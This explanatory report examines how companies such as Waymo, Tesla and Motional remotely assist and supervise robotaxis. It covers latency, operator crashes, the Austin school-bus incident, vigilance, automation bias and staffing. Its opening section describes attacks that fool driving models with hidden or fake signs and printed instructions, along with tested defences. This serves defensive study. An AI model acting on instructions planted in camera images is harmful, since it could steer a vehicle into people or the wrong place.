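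Neither study attacked a commercial robot. The models had only camera images, without a robotaxi's maps and other sensors, and developers have released stronger models since. The rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for any fleet on the road, but they are a warning to developers who plan to let such a model make driving decisions unchecked.

### Defences and their costs

A detailed map makes it harder to fool a car by hiding a sign. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when its camera doesn't detect the sign. Waymo's cars rely partly on high-definition maps, according to CBS News. But a fake sign can still work, because a car can't ignore every sign that is missing from its map when crossing guards and road crews hold up real ones.

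Additional sensors help most against disguises. A heat camera, for example, might detect a person inside a cardboard box. Extra sensors help much less against a sign or a note, because the robot's regular camera may be the only sensor that can read it, so the others can't be used to check the text.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against printed instructions. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75% with GPT-4o, 99% with Gemini and 100% with Qwen. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate query cut them by 85%, 90% and 100%. Blanking out all text before the model received the image stopped every attack in 5,400 trials.

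On a sorting table, that last defence has almost no drawbacks. But a delivery robot that has to find a house number, or a car that meets a handwritten detour notice, would lose information it needs. It is probably safer to let the model read signs and add a separate program that takes no instructions from text and can block any movement towards an obstacle. This would have protected the research vehicle from a collision, though it would not stop a sign from sending a robot down the wrong street.

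### What a supervisor can add

A person who sees Carr through a car's camera knows that the stop sign on his chest is not an order to traffic. Most people would also wonder why a cardboard box was crossing a traffic circle. These judgements rely on knowing what people tend to do and why, and a remote assistant can apply that knowledge to a trick no engineer has anticipated.

People can also connect events that each car meets separately. A Waymo investigator told Denver police that the company had recorded about 30 incidents involving the same suspect. The software in each car may have treated the man's cones as one more obstacle. Once staff recognize the pattern, they can warn colleagues, route cars away from him or call the police sooner.

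Human oversight requires someone to be looking. A cone on the hood stops the car, which alerts a supervisor, but the supervisor can't remove the cone remotely. A hidden stop sign alerts nobody, because the software doesn't detect a sign and so registers no uncertainty. A printed instruction that the model accepts also alerts nobody, because the model produces a definite command with a reason attached, which may pass a confidence threshold.

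Someone already watching the video might still notice. But a car at 30 mph covers about 40 metres in three seconds, and in that time the watcher would have to see the sign, realise that the car was about to act on it, and send a stop command. If nobody stops the car in time, the operator learns of the trick only afterwards, perhaps from a crash.

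## How a robot asks for help and how an operator directs it

When a car's software detects a problem, the car can ask remote staff for help before it acts. In one example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car comes to a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern and asks a remote agent which lane they close.

### One help request from start to finish

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its cars contact an agent in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even when the software could confidently proceed. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. For example, a truck blocking the view at a construction site might pull away and reveal a sign with an arrow before an agent answers.

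Motional's staff step in when a car has stopped and doesn't start again. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, something may be blocking a sensor, or the only way forward may break a traffic rule, such as the rule against crossing a lane divider. Usually, though, the car has several possible paths and the software can't choose one. At Tesla, passengers can also ask for help and talk to the operator.

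*Vehicle Control and Guidance*, a Zoox patent application (Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues, 2020), describes a more formal trigger. The car requests guidance when a scene violates an "operating constraint", a limit on how the vehicle may drive. The application describes what Zoox considered building, and its current cars may work differently.

These different triggers would make request counts hard to compare even if the companies published them. A company whose cars ask early, as a precaution, will record more requests than one whose cars wait until they are stuck, even if the software is equally good.

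Free agents wait in a common pool, and Waymo's system sends each request to one who is certified to handle it. Agents take a separate test for each type of request, and each agent's account opens only the tools that the agent has qualified to use. An agent qualified only to check whether a car is empty or needs cleaning therefore can't suggest a path around an obstacle. If an agent logs out for a break, the system gives the agent's tasks to someone else.

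The agent then has to understand the scene. Waymo's agents see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. A cone the software has missed will appear only in the video. Agents can also rewind the video, which helps when an officer waved a minute ago and has since turned away.

Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see the car's planned next move. Motional's agents get only the feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors, and can't see or hear inside the cabin.

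At the construction site, the agent only has to say which lane is closed. In other cases, Waymo's agents can ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex ones, propose a path. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. Motional's agents approve a plan or draw a path on the screen. Motional has also described a model that learns from earlier sessions and suggests a path for the agent to review. In the Zoox design, the agent sends waypoints (positions for the car to pass through) and can specify which way the car should face at each one.

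Waymo's average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the transmission delay. Motional also aims to answer within seconds, but says a particularly tricky case may keep the car waiting for a minute.

### How the car checks an answer

All seven companies told the senator that the car checks an answer before acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, and the agent suggested that it merge back into the road. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo says it tests whether its cars refuse unsafe paths with every software release.

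Motional says that a car may need help because the only way forward breaks a traffic rule, but also that the car rejects any suggestion that breaks driving rules. Presumably an agent can relax some rules, such as the one about lane dividers, but not others. Motional gives driving over a kerb and cutting across a parking lot as examples of moves that its cars will reject.

Human approval can therefore let a car do things it would not do alone. In one example from Waymo, an agent helped a car make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street, apparently by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars traditionally avoid. This help is useful, but it goes beyond supplying a missing fact.

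Zoox's *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance*, a job advertisement, describes human guidance as "human sensor" data that the software combines with the rest of its information. The advertisement doesn't explain the method, but a simple calculation shows what combining them could mean. Suppose the software gives a 60% probability that the cones close the left lane and 40% that they close the right one. An agent who is right 95% of the time answers "right". The probability that the left lane is the closed one becomes

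(0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

The agent's answer has reversed the software's own estimate. Now suppose that lidar gives a 99.9% probability that something solid is blocking the path, and the same agent says the path is clear. The probability of an obstacle falls only to about 98%, so the car should still refuse to move. (Both calculations assume that the agent and the software make mistakes independently.)

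This kind of check would be good at catching advice to drive into something, because the car has strong evidence of its own about obstacles. It would be much worse at catching a wrong answer about what a scene means, because the car usually asks about that when its own evidence is weak.

### How a session ends

If the car accepts the answer and drives on, Waymo's agent returns to the pool and may help a different car next. If remote help fails, someone has to go to the vehicle. Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send field staff, while Waymo has a roadside team that can retrieve a car manually.

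Sometimes a person on the scene is quicker than a remote operator. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo car. While in contact with the company, he took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

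The companies also keep records of each session. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote-assistance tool, and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility adds every proposal from an agent to the vehicle's log. It also records agents' screens, but doesn't keep the raw data that the car streamed to them. The screen recording could be important after a crash, because an investigator needs to know what the agent could see as well as what the agent advised.

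### From advice to direct control

The table lists the main kinds of answer, from the least control over the car to the most.

| Form of answer | Example | What the person determines |
|---|---|---|
| Label, or yes or no | Which lane a row of cones closes (Waymo) | One fact about the scene |
| Lane request | Use a particular lane (Waymo) | The lane, while the software plans the motion |
| Approval | Allow a manoeuvre outside pre-approved behaviour (May Mobility) | Whether the car may carry out its own plan |
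| Drawn path | A line around an obstacle (Motional) | The route over a short distance |
| Nudge | A short, slow move forwards or backwards (Tesla) | The direction and timing of one move |
| Direct control | Driving at up to 10 mph (Tesla) | Steering and speed |

Six of the seven companies say their remote staff can't drive the vehicles. Aurora says its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder has none to misuse. May Mobility's agents also have no access to the controls. Waymo has an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph. It resembles Tesla's nudge, but Waymo reserves it for getting cars onto the shoulder of a fast road.

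Vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman doubts that these categories are so clear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person can become a driver by providing just one additional input, even without an accelerator. He also suggests that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, before it returns to Level 4. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but a human must watch the road and respond to it.

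This argument is weak for the question about the cones, since the agent supplies one fact and the car continues to monitor traffic. It is more persuasive when an agent approves a path that the software would not have taken alone, because the human is then partly responsible for responding to the road. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited its remote assistance in 2025, considered whether the work was really remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo's practices follow industry guidance.

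### Tesla's direct control

Tesla allows direct control only after an operator has tried every other available option. Operators use it to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Besides the speed limits, Tesla's letter lists these conditions: the operator has to start from a standstill, the software limits acceleration, and it checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the vehicle before the car accepts any commands.

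Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA show that operators have crashed vehicles while using this control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five such crashes among 36 robotaxi incident reports.

In Austin in July 2025, a car would not go forward and a safety monitor asked for support. Electrek (2026) reports that the remote operator accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator in Austin hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a remotely driven car in Houston hit a tree stump.

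The other two crashes happened in August. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the car touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph as the operator moved it forward. In Austin, an operator drove a car into a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. Both cars were empty, and the crashes caused only property damage.

Lambert writes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is true but doesn't show how risky takeovers are, because a takeover that ends safely doesn't produce a crash report. Five crashes in ten takeovers would be terrible, while five in 10,000 might be acceptable for such slow manoeuvres. Tesla hasn't disclosed the total number of takeovers, but it has probably grown with the fleet. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla's registered autonomous vehicles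 in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November.

The reports are also hard to count because only three of the five crashes carry the official code for a remote operator. The other two became identifiable when Tesla published its crash narratives in May 2026. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the January filing, labels the automated driving system "Verified Engaged", although the narrative describes a remote operator taking control. A search of only the coded fields could easily miss this crash.

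It is also unclear whether direct control was a last resort each time. In January, the safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the published narrative goes straight from that request to the takeover. The operator may have tried a suggested path first, but the narrative doesn't mention one.

The speed cap made these crashes milder, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed and at 10 mph is a ninth of its value at 30 mph. But at least four of the five cars hit something stationary, including the parked SUV in Dallas. Operators who start from a standstill have time to study such objects, so slow speed alone evidently doesn't give them a good enough sense of where the sides of the car are.

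### How people direct drones and other robots

A drone pilot can switch between giving instructions and steering. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, works with a ground-control program called QGroundControl, where the pilot can draw a route as a series of waypoints before take-off. During the flight, the pilot can pause the drone, click a point on the map to send it there, or order it to return or land. The autopilot carries out the command by adjusting the motors many times a second, which no person could do over a radio link.

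The pilot can also fly with two control sticks. In PX4's position mode, the sticks set the direction and speed, and a multirotor drone brakes and hovers when the pilot lets go. This is remote driving in the sense used for cars, but the software still balances the drone. PX4 can also refuse a route with a waypoint outside a geofence, a boundary the operator sets in advance. If the link fails, the drone hovers, returns or lands, depending on the pilot's earlier settings.

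A warehouse arm can often work with much simpler answers. When the arm can't find a safe grip, a remote operator can look at a picture of the bin and mark the item to pick or the place to grip it. The items normally lie still while the arm waits, so a delay slows the work but seldom makes the answer wrong.

Steering a sidewalk delivery robot remotely is less risky than steering a car, because the robot moves at about walking pace and can usually stop without blocking traffic. The risk rises when it has to cross a road. If it stops halfway to wait for an answer, it is in the path of cars, and an operator may have to decide quickly whether it should go on or turn back.

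### Latency

Latency is the delay in getting images to the operator or a command back to the robot. Cameras capture the images, a computer compresses them, and they travel over a mobile network and the internet to another computer, which displays them. A command is much smaller than a video stream, which probably explains why Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from car to operator and only 80 milliseconds on the way back.

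The companies' figures come from their letters and from later correspondence that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published. The table also gives the distance a car would cover during each delay, which is its speed multiplied by the delay. Ten mph is 4.47 metres per second, and 30 mph is 13.4.

| Reported delay | Milliseconds | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, general range | 100–140 | 0.4–0.6 m | 1.3–1.9 m |
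| Waymo, US centres, median | 150 | 0.7 m | 2.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 0.9 m | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad, median | 250 | 1.1 m | 3.4 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 | 0.4 m | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |

Tesla and Aurora gave no latency figures. The omission matters more for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive vehicles remotely. The other companies' figures aren't fully comparable because some are medians and others are worst cases. With a median of 150 milliseconds, half of the messages take longer, and the median doesn't show how much longer.

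Waymo and Senator Markey's office disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo says its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The senator's office replies that the delay from abroad is two-thirds higher. Both can be right, because light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) adds only about 8 milliseconds. The Philippines are roughly 11,000 kilometres from California, which adds at least 55 milliseconds and explains more than half of the 100-millisecond difference.

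Suppose someone drives a car remotely at 10 mph with Motional's delays (Motional's own staff don't do this), and a child steps into the road. The image takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator, and the brake command takes 80 milliseconds to return. This latency adds about 1.7 metres (4.47 m/s × 0.38 s) to the distance the car travels before braking, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

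The full stopping distance is

speed × (delay to operator + reaction time + delay to car) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

If the operator takes one second to react and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops after about 8.7 metres, compared with 7.0 for a driver inside the car who reacts equally quickly. At 30 mph, the distances are about 41 and 36 metres. Latency also makes steering harder, because the operator is correcting for a position the car has already left.

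Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. But latency probably doesn't explain Tesla's slowest crashes. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about 7 centimetres in 380 milliseconds. In the Dallas crash, the operator more likely misjudged the gap.

### Does advice tolerate delay?

The companies argue that a late answer only keeps the car waiting. This is convincing for the construction site, where the cones will probably be in the same place half a second later. Waymo says that if the connection fails, its cars can keep driving until they find a safe place to stop.

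Markey's office objects that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation, and that an agent who sees old images may give outdated advice. It also points out that nobody has established how much latency is safe for remote assistance.

Outdated advice can be dangerous, but transmission delay is a small part of the problem. Suppose an agent takes five seconds to study a scene and answer. With Waymo's median delays in both directions, the answer arrives after about 5.3 seconds from a US centre and 5.5 from abroad. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers about 36 metres in either case. If the car can't safely handle advice based on a scene from five seconds ago, it will have the same problem with an agent in Arizona as with one abroad.

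Changing Lanes makes a better case for caring about where agents work. It argues that accountability and oversight are harder when agents are in another country, which would be true even without latency.

The senator's office also argues that cars stop when they lose contact because they depend on timely human help. This seems only partly right, since a car that can pull over safely by itself needs help only to complete its trip. The office has a stronger point when it questions whether the car can always reach a safe place alone. Even if it can't, and stops in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine, a tenth of a second of latency matters far less than whether help takes ten seconds or ten minutes.

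The most serious problem for the companies is that a car may accept advice that is wrong or no longer applies, as happened with the Waymo car that passed a school bus. Markey's office suggests that latency may have contributed, but gives no evidence. The case shows that the car's own check can fail to reject advice that leads it to break the law.

A delay can also combine with a misread signal. Suppose a police officer waves a car through a junction, and the car asks an agent to confirm the signal. The agent says yes, but by then the officer has raised a hand to stop the car and let an ambulance cross. The car checks its path again and finds nothing in the way. Software that couldn't interpret the first gesture may not interpret the second either, so the car could drive in front of the ambulance.

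One defence is to make answers expire. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, but doesn't say in its letter how long a command remains valid. An answer about an officer's signal might reasonably last a few seconds, while one about cones could last longer. It would be safer still to cancel the answer and have the car ask again whenever the officer moves, even if the software can't interpret the movement.

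## How supervisors make mistakes

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up students on the opposite side of the road. Its red lights were strobing, and its two stop arms were out. (A stop arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the side of a bus to hold traffic in place.)

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo that passed a school bus after a remote assistant answered its question incorrectly. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The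 Waymo then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and so did the car behind it. There was no crash.

### The recall and the passings that followed it

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. On 22 September 2025, one in Atlanta stopped at first, then drove around the front of a bus and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation into the behaviour that October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Austin's school district had documented 19 passings by late November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

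Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and start moving to clear the way. Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated every affected car by 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the passings continued, with Austin's count reaching 23 by late January. The fault in the recall may not have been involved in the East Oltorf Street incident, since the car did not move until a person gave it a wrong answer. A software update that stops cars from setting off by themselves does not help when an agent releases them.

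On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most of the school bus passings it had identified came after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A car gets a citation only if somebody records the passing, so the lack of citations is only partly reassuring. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has enforcement cameras on its buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a passing.

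Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and praised the Austin district for bringing human violations down from more than 10,000 a year. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars are perhaps ten times worse. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, but settling the question requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week nationwide.

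### What is known about the wrong answer

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the evidence, though the article correctly describes the investigation as ongoing. NTSB has established that the agent's answer was wrong and that the car moved after receiving it, but not why the agent answered "No". Its account doesn't cover what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent looked, or whether "unclear" was a possible answer.

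It is also unknown why the car acted on the agent's answer. The software may have had low confidence in its reading of the lights, and so little evidence to weigh against that answer. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the school district had met in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions", so the lights were probably a known difficulty. But the stop arms were also out, and NTSB has not reported whether the software detected them.

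In September 2026, the NTSB was still determining the probable cause. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January. The NTSB can recommend changes but not require them. Lung and Carlson write that transport companies typically adopt its recommendations, but Koopman notes that many of those on automated driving never got a satisfactory response.

Waymo has disclosed little. Senator Markey had asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. On 17 February, five weeks after the Austin passing, Waymo declined, calling the information confidential. The NTSB published the agent's answer two weeks later.

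### Missing context, narrow questions and haste

A driver on East Oltorf Street could have watched the bus slow down and pull up beside a group of children, but a remote assistant joins partway through, perhaps seconds after finishing with a car in another city. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, but they must first suspect that the last minute matters. The Austin agent may also have seen other cars driving past the bus, normally a sign that its signals are off.

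The question was awkward because it combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either part was false. It also directed attention to the signals and away from what the car should do. An agent who is checking signals may not think about the children on the pavement. Asking "Is there any reason to wait?" would encourage the agent to look more widely, although the answer would take longer and might be harder for software to use. An easier improvement would be to split the question in two and add a "can't tell" button that keeps the car where it is.

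Agents also have reasons to hurry. Waymo measures their performance by correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Both measures are sensible because a stopped car may be holding up traffic. But an agent who only glances at a video feed could look between a strobe's flashes and miss it. Nobody has shown that this happened in Austin.

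### Watching when little happens

Unlike a remote assistant who answers requests, a person who watches a robot continuously may wait hours for a reason to act. People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people miss more signals after the first half-hour of watching. He did the work after the air force had asked why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times every half-hour it made a double jump, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. When Mackworth gave people half an hour off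 after each half-hour of watching, the decline largely disappeared.

A fleet supervisor's task is harder than that of Mackworth's volunteers in one respect, because rarer events are generally easier to miss. The volunteers had 24 events an hour to detect, whereas a safety driver may go weeks without seeing the vehicle make a dangerous error. But a street is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, so Mackworth's percentages can't be applied to robots.

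The best-known failure of this kind occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and never correctly predicted her path.

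The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked at any time. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked up about one second before the crash. A person needs roughly that long just to react, and a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres in that time. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers. Streaming a show at work is worse than losing concentration, but Uber had given her a job in which looking away had no consequences on almost every night. She was sitting in the car with a brake pedal and a direct view of the road, so moving supervisors closer to the robot would not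 have solved this problem.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured two forms of it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simple flight simulator had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain readings. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced the readings and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and the researchers correctly told the students that the gauges were always right.

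When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

Experience helps people resist a machine's wrong suggestions, but perhaps not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

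Both forms of the error could occur in a robot fleet. Operators who are used to cars requesting help may assume that a car has no problem if it hasn't sent a request. Agents who approve plans the car proposes, as Motional's do, may approve a bad one because the earlier ones were fine.

Automation bias explains the Austin answer less well, because the car sent a question without recommending an answer. Habit may still have played a part. Waymo's cars also send questions as a precaution, so suppose that 98 of every 100 questions about active bus signals concern a bus that is merely parked. An agent who always answers "No" would then be right 98% of the time and look excellent on a report that measures correctness.

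### Who steps in, and what catches the eye

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues tested whether experience affects when people intervene. Their 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, each with a place where the robot would get into difficulty. Everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

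The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Robots helped by novices covered about as much ground as a robot with no help, while those helped by intermediate and experienced participants covered more. In one tunnel, though, the robot alone did better than people did. Its only mistake there came near the end, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, and few participants recognised and corrected this.

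Novices were also about as confident as experts. On average, they rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for the intermediate group, although only 19 people answered. Supervisors' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they need more training.

These results are tentative because there were only five experts, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make differences between the groups look more certain than they are. The robot was also slow and alone in a tunnel, where waiting was often wise. The novices' habit of stepping in early might work better on a freeway.

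Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, but this leaves them dependent on the robot to detect its own errors.

The eye-tracking study by Zhou and colleagues suggests why a person watching several robots may overlook one that has stopped. Twelve untrained people watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views of each. Their eyes moved to a robot more often during fine arm movements than would be expected from the share of time those movements took up, and less often than expected when it was driving or idle. One participant reported being bored when a robot got stuck, and looked back when it seemed to have found something.

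A stuck robot is often the one that needs help, so this is a bad way to divide attention. But the study did not test whether anyone missed an error, and participants had to talk to the robots, which may have changed where they looked. Some participants also doubted their own explanations of why they had looked somewhere, even though they were watching a replay only minutes later. Investigators who ask an agent about an answer from months ago are likely to have similar trouble.

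### Training, shifts and fatigue

Waymo's agents take a test for each type of request, train on simulations built from recorded events, and recertify every six months. Applicants also take colour-blindness and spatial-recognition tests. Motional's training lasts about 60 days, and May Mobility's trainees work with live vehicles on private roads before moving to public roads.

This should prevent errors of ignorance, such as not knowing what a stop arm means. But under Waymo's rules, the agent in Austin should have held a certificate for that type of question. A certificate shows only that someone could answer correctly during a test, when they knew they were being checked.

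Four companies gave working hours in their letters to the senator.

| Company | Working time | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| Waymo | Typically 9-hour shifts, some overnight | Agents can log out whenever they are tired |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, and 30 minutes for lunch |
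| May Mobility | Just under 7 hours of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, and 30 minutes for lunch |

Aurora's shifts look long, especially at night, though the strain depends on how often the trucks request help, which Aurora hasn't disclosed. May Mobility's schedule is the most careful of the four. But Mackworth's volunteers got markedly worse within an hour, so none of these schedules would keep someone alert while continuously watching a quiet screen. They are much better suited to people who answer requests.

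Fatigue programmes also depend on honest reports. Before each shift, May Mobility's agents fill in a questionnaire about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue. Tesla lets operators stop if they report symptoms, but those it finds drowsy on duty may lose their jobs, so an exhausted operator might reasonably keep quiet and hope nobody notices. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. This keeps careless agents from handling more cars, but it may also discourage agents from admitting errors that no one else has seen.

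Drug testing doesn't rely on agents to be honest about their drug use. Waymo tests a random 45% of its agents every three months, so an agent has about a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of going a year without a test. Aurora described testing applicants and then anyone a manager suspects, which depends more on managers noticing drug use.

### The agents in the Philippines

Senator Markey asked seven companies how they supervise and qualify overseas staff and whether their operators hold driving licences. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, through outside vendors. The other six companies said that everyone who assists their American vehicles works in the United States.

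Waymo's agents in the Philippines must hold a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. They train on local American road rules and leave emergencies to the senior US team. Waymo's position is that the agents never drive, so they don't need to qualify as American drivers. (Whether the law agrees is a separate matter.)

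Critics reasonably argue that advice about what a scene means depends on local knowledge. A person who learned to drive in Manila, for example, may never have waited behind a school bus's stop arm. But a driving licence is weak evidence of that knowledge. It shows that someone once passed a test in a car, and an American who passed 20 years ago may have forgotten the rules for school buses. A short test with video of real buses would probably be better evidence.

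The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so the case does not support the argument against overseas staff, but it doesn't show that agents abroad are equally good either. The Novi centre also responded helpfully eleven days later, when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an agent at the centre called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Comparing the centres' error rates on the same type of request would settle the dispute. Waymo measures its agents' correctness, so it could presumably calculate these rates, but it has not published them.

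### Audits, second opinions and the right to refuse

Tesla's weekly audits cover only some sessions, and Waymo's team leads use sampled events in monthly coaching. Random samples reveal habits but tend to miss rare mistakes. If an agent answers 1,000 requests a week and gets one wrong, reviewers who check 2% of the answers will find about one of that agent's errors a year. Reviewers could instead check every answer that let a car proceed near a school bus, a much smaller set. In Austin, cameras on the buses did some of this checking for Waymo.

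A second opinion can prevent the error before the car moves. Suppose wrongly passing a bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should go only if the probability that the bus's signals are active is below about 0.1%. If the software's initial estimate is 25% and an agent who is right 95% of the time says the signals are off, the probability falls to about 1.7%, still about 17 times the limit. If a second, equally good agent agrees, it falls to about 0.09%, just under the limit.

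A second opinion helps only if the two agents make their mistakes independently. Two people given the same murky video and confusing question will often make the same mistake. The second agent should at least not see the first one's answer, and might start from an earlier point in the recording. Second opinions also take staff time, so a company would have to reserve them for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

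The companies rely most on the robot's ability to reject a supervisor's advice. This protects a car better against advice that would make it hit something than against a wrong answer about what a scene means. In Austin, for example, no obstacle was blocking the car's path.

Under a stricter rule, the agent's answer "Yes, the signals are active" could hold the car at once, but "No" could release it only if the software also detected that the stop arms were in. This would sometimes strand a car behind a parked bus with a broken arm, and a senior agent would have to step in. That seems a minor drawback, and the rule would have stopped the car on East Oltorf Street if the software could detect the arms.

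A company can also keep its cars away from a situation that its software and staff keep getting wrong. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses picked up and dropped off students, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests Waymo could have put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route around the buses. Its cars kept passing the buses after the November fix, so Waymo should have done one of these things until it could show the problem was gone.

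## How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling. Getting a second opinion about a school bus occupies two agents instead of one, so a company that wants more checking needs more staff or fewer robots per person.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo define NT as how long a robot can work alone before its average performance drops below a set minimum, and IT as the average time a person needs to return the robot to a state where it can safely be left alone again.

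Suppose an operator has just finished helping one robot. That robot will run for NT before it needs help again, and in the meantime the operator can help NT ÷ IT other robots. Adding the first robot gives the formula

FO = NT/IT + 1.

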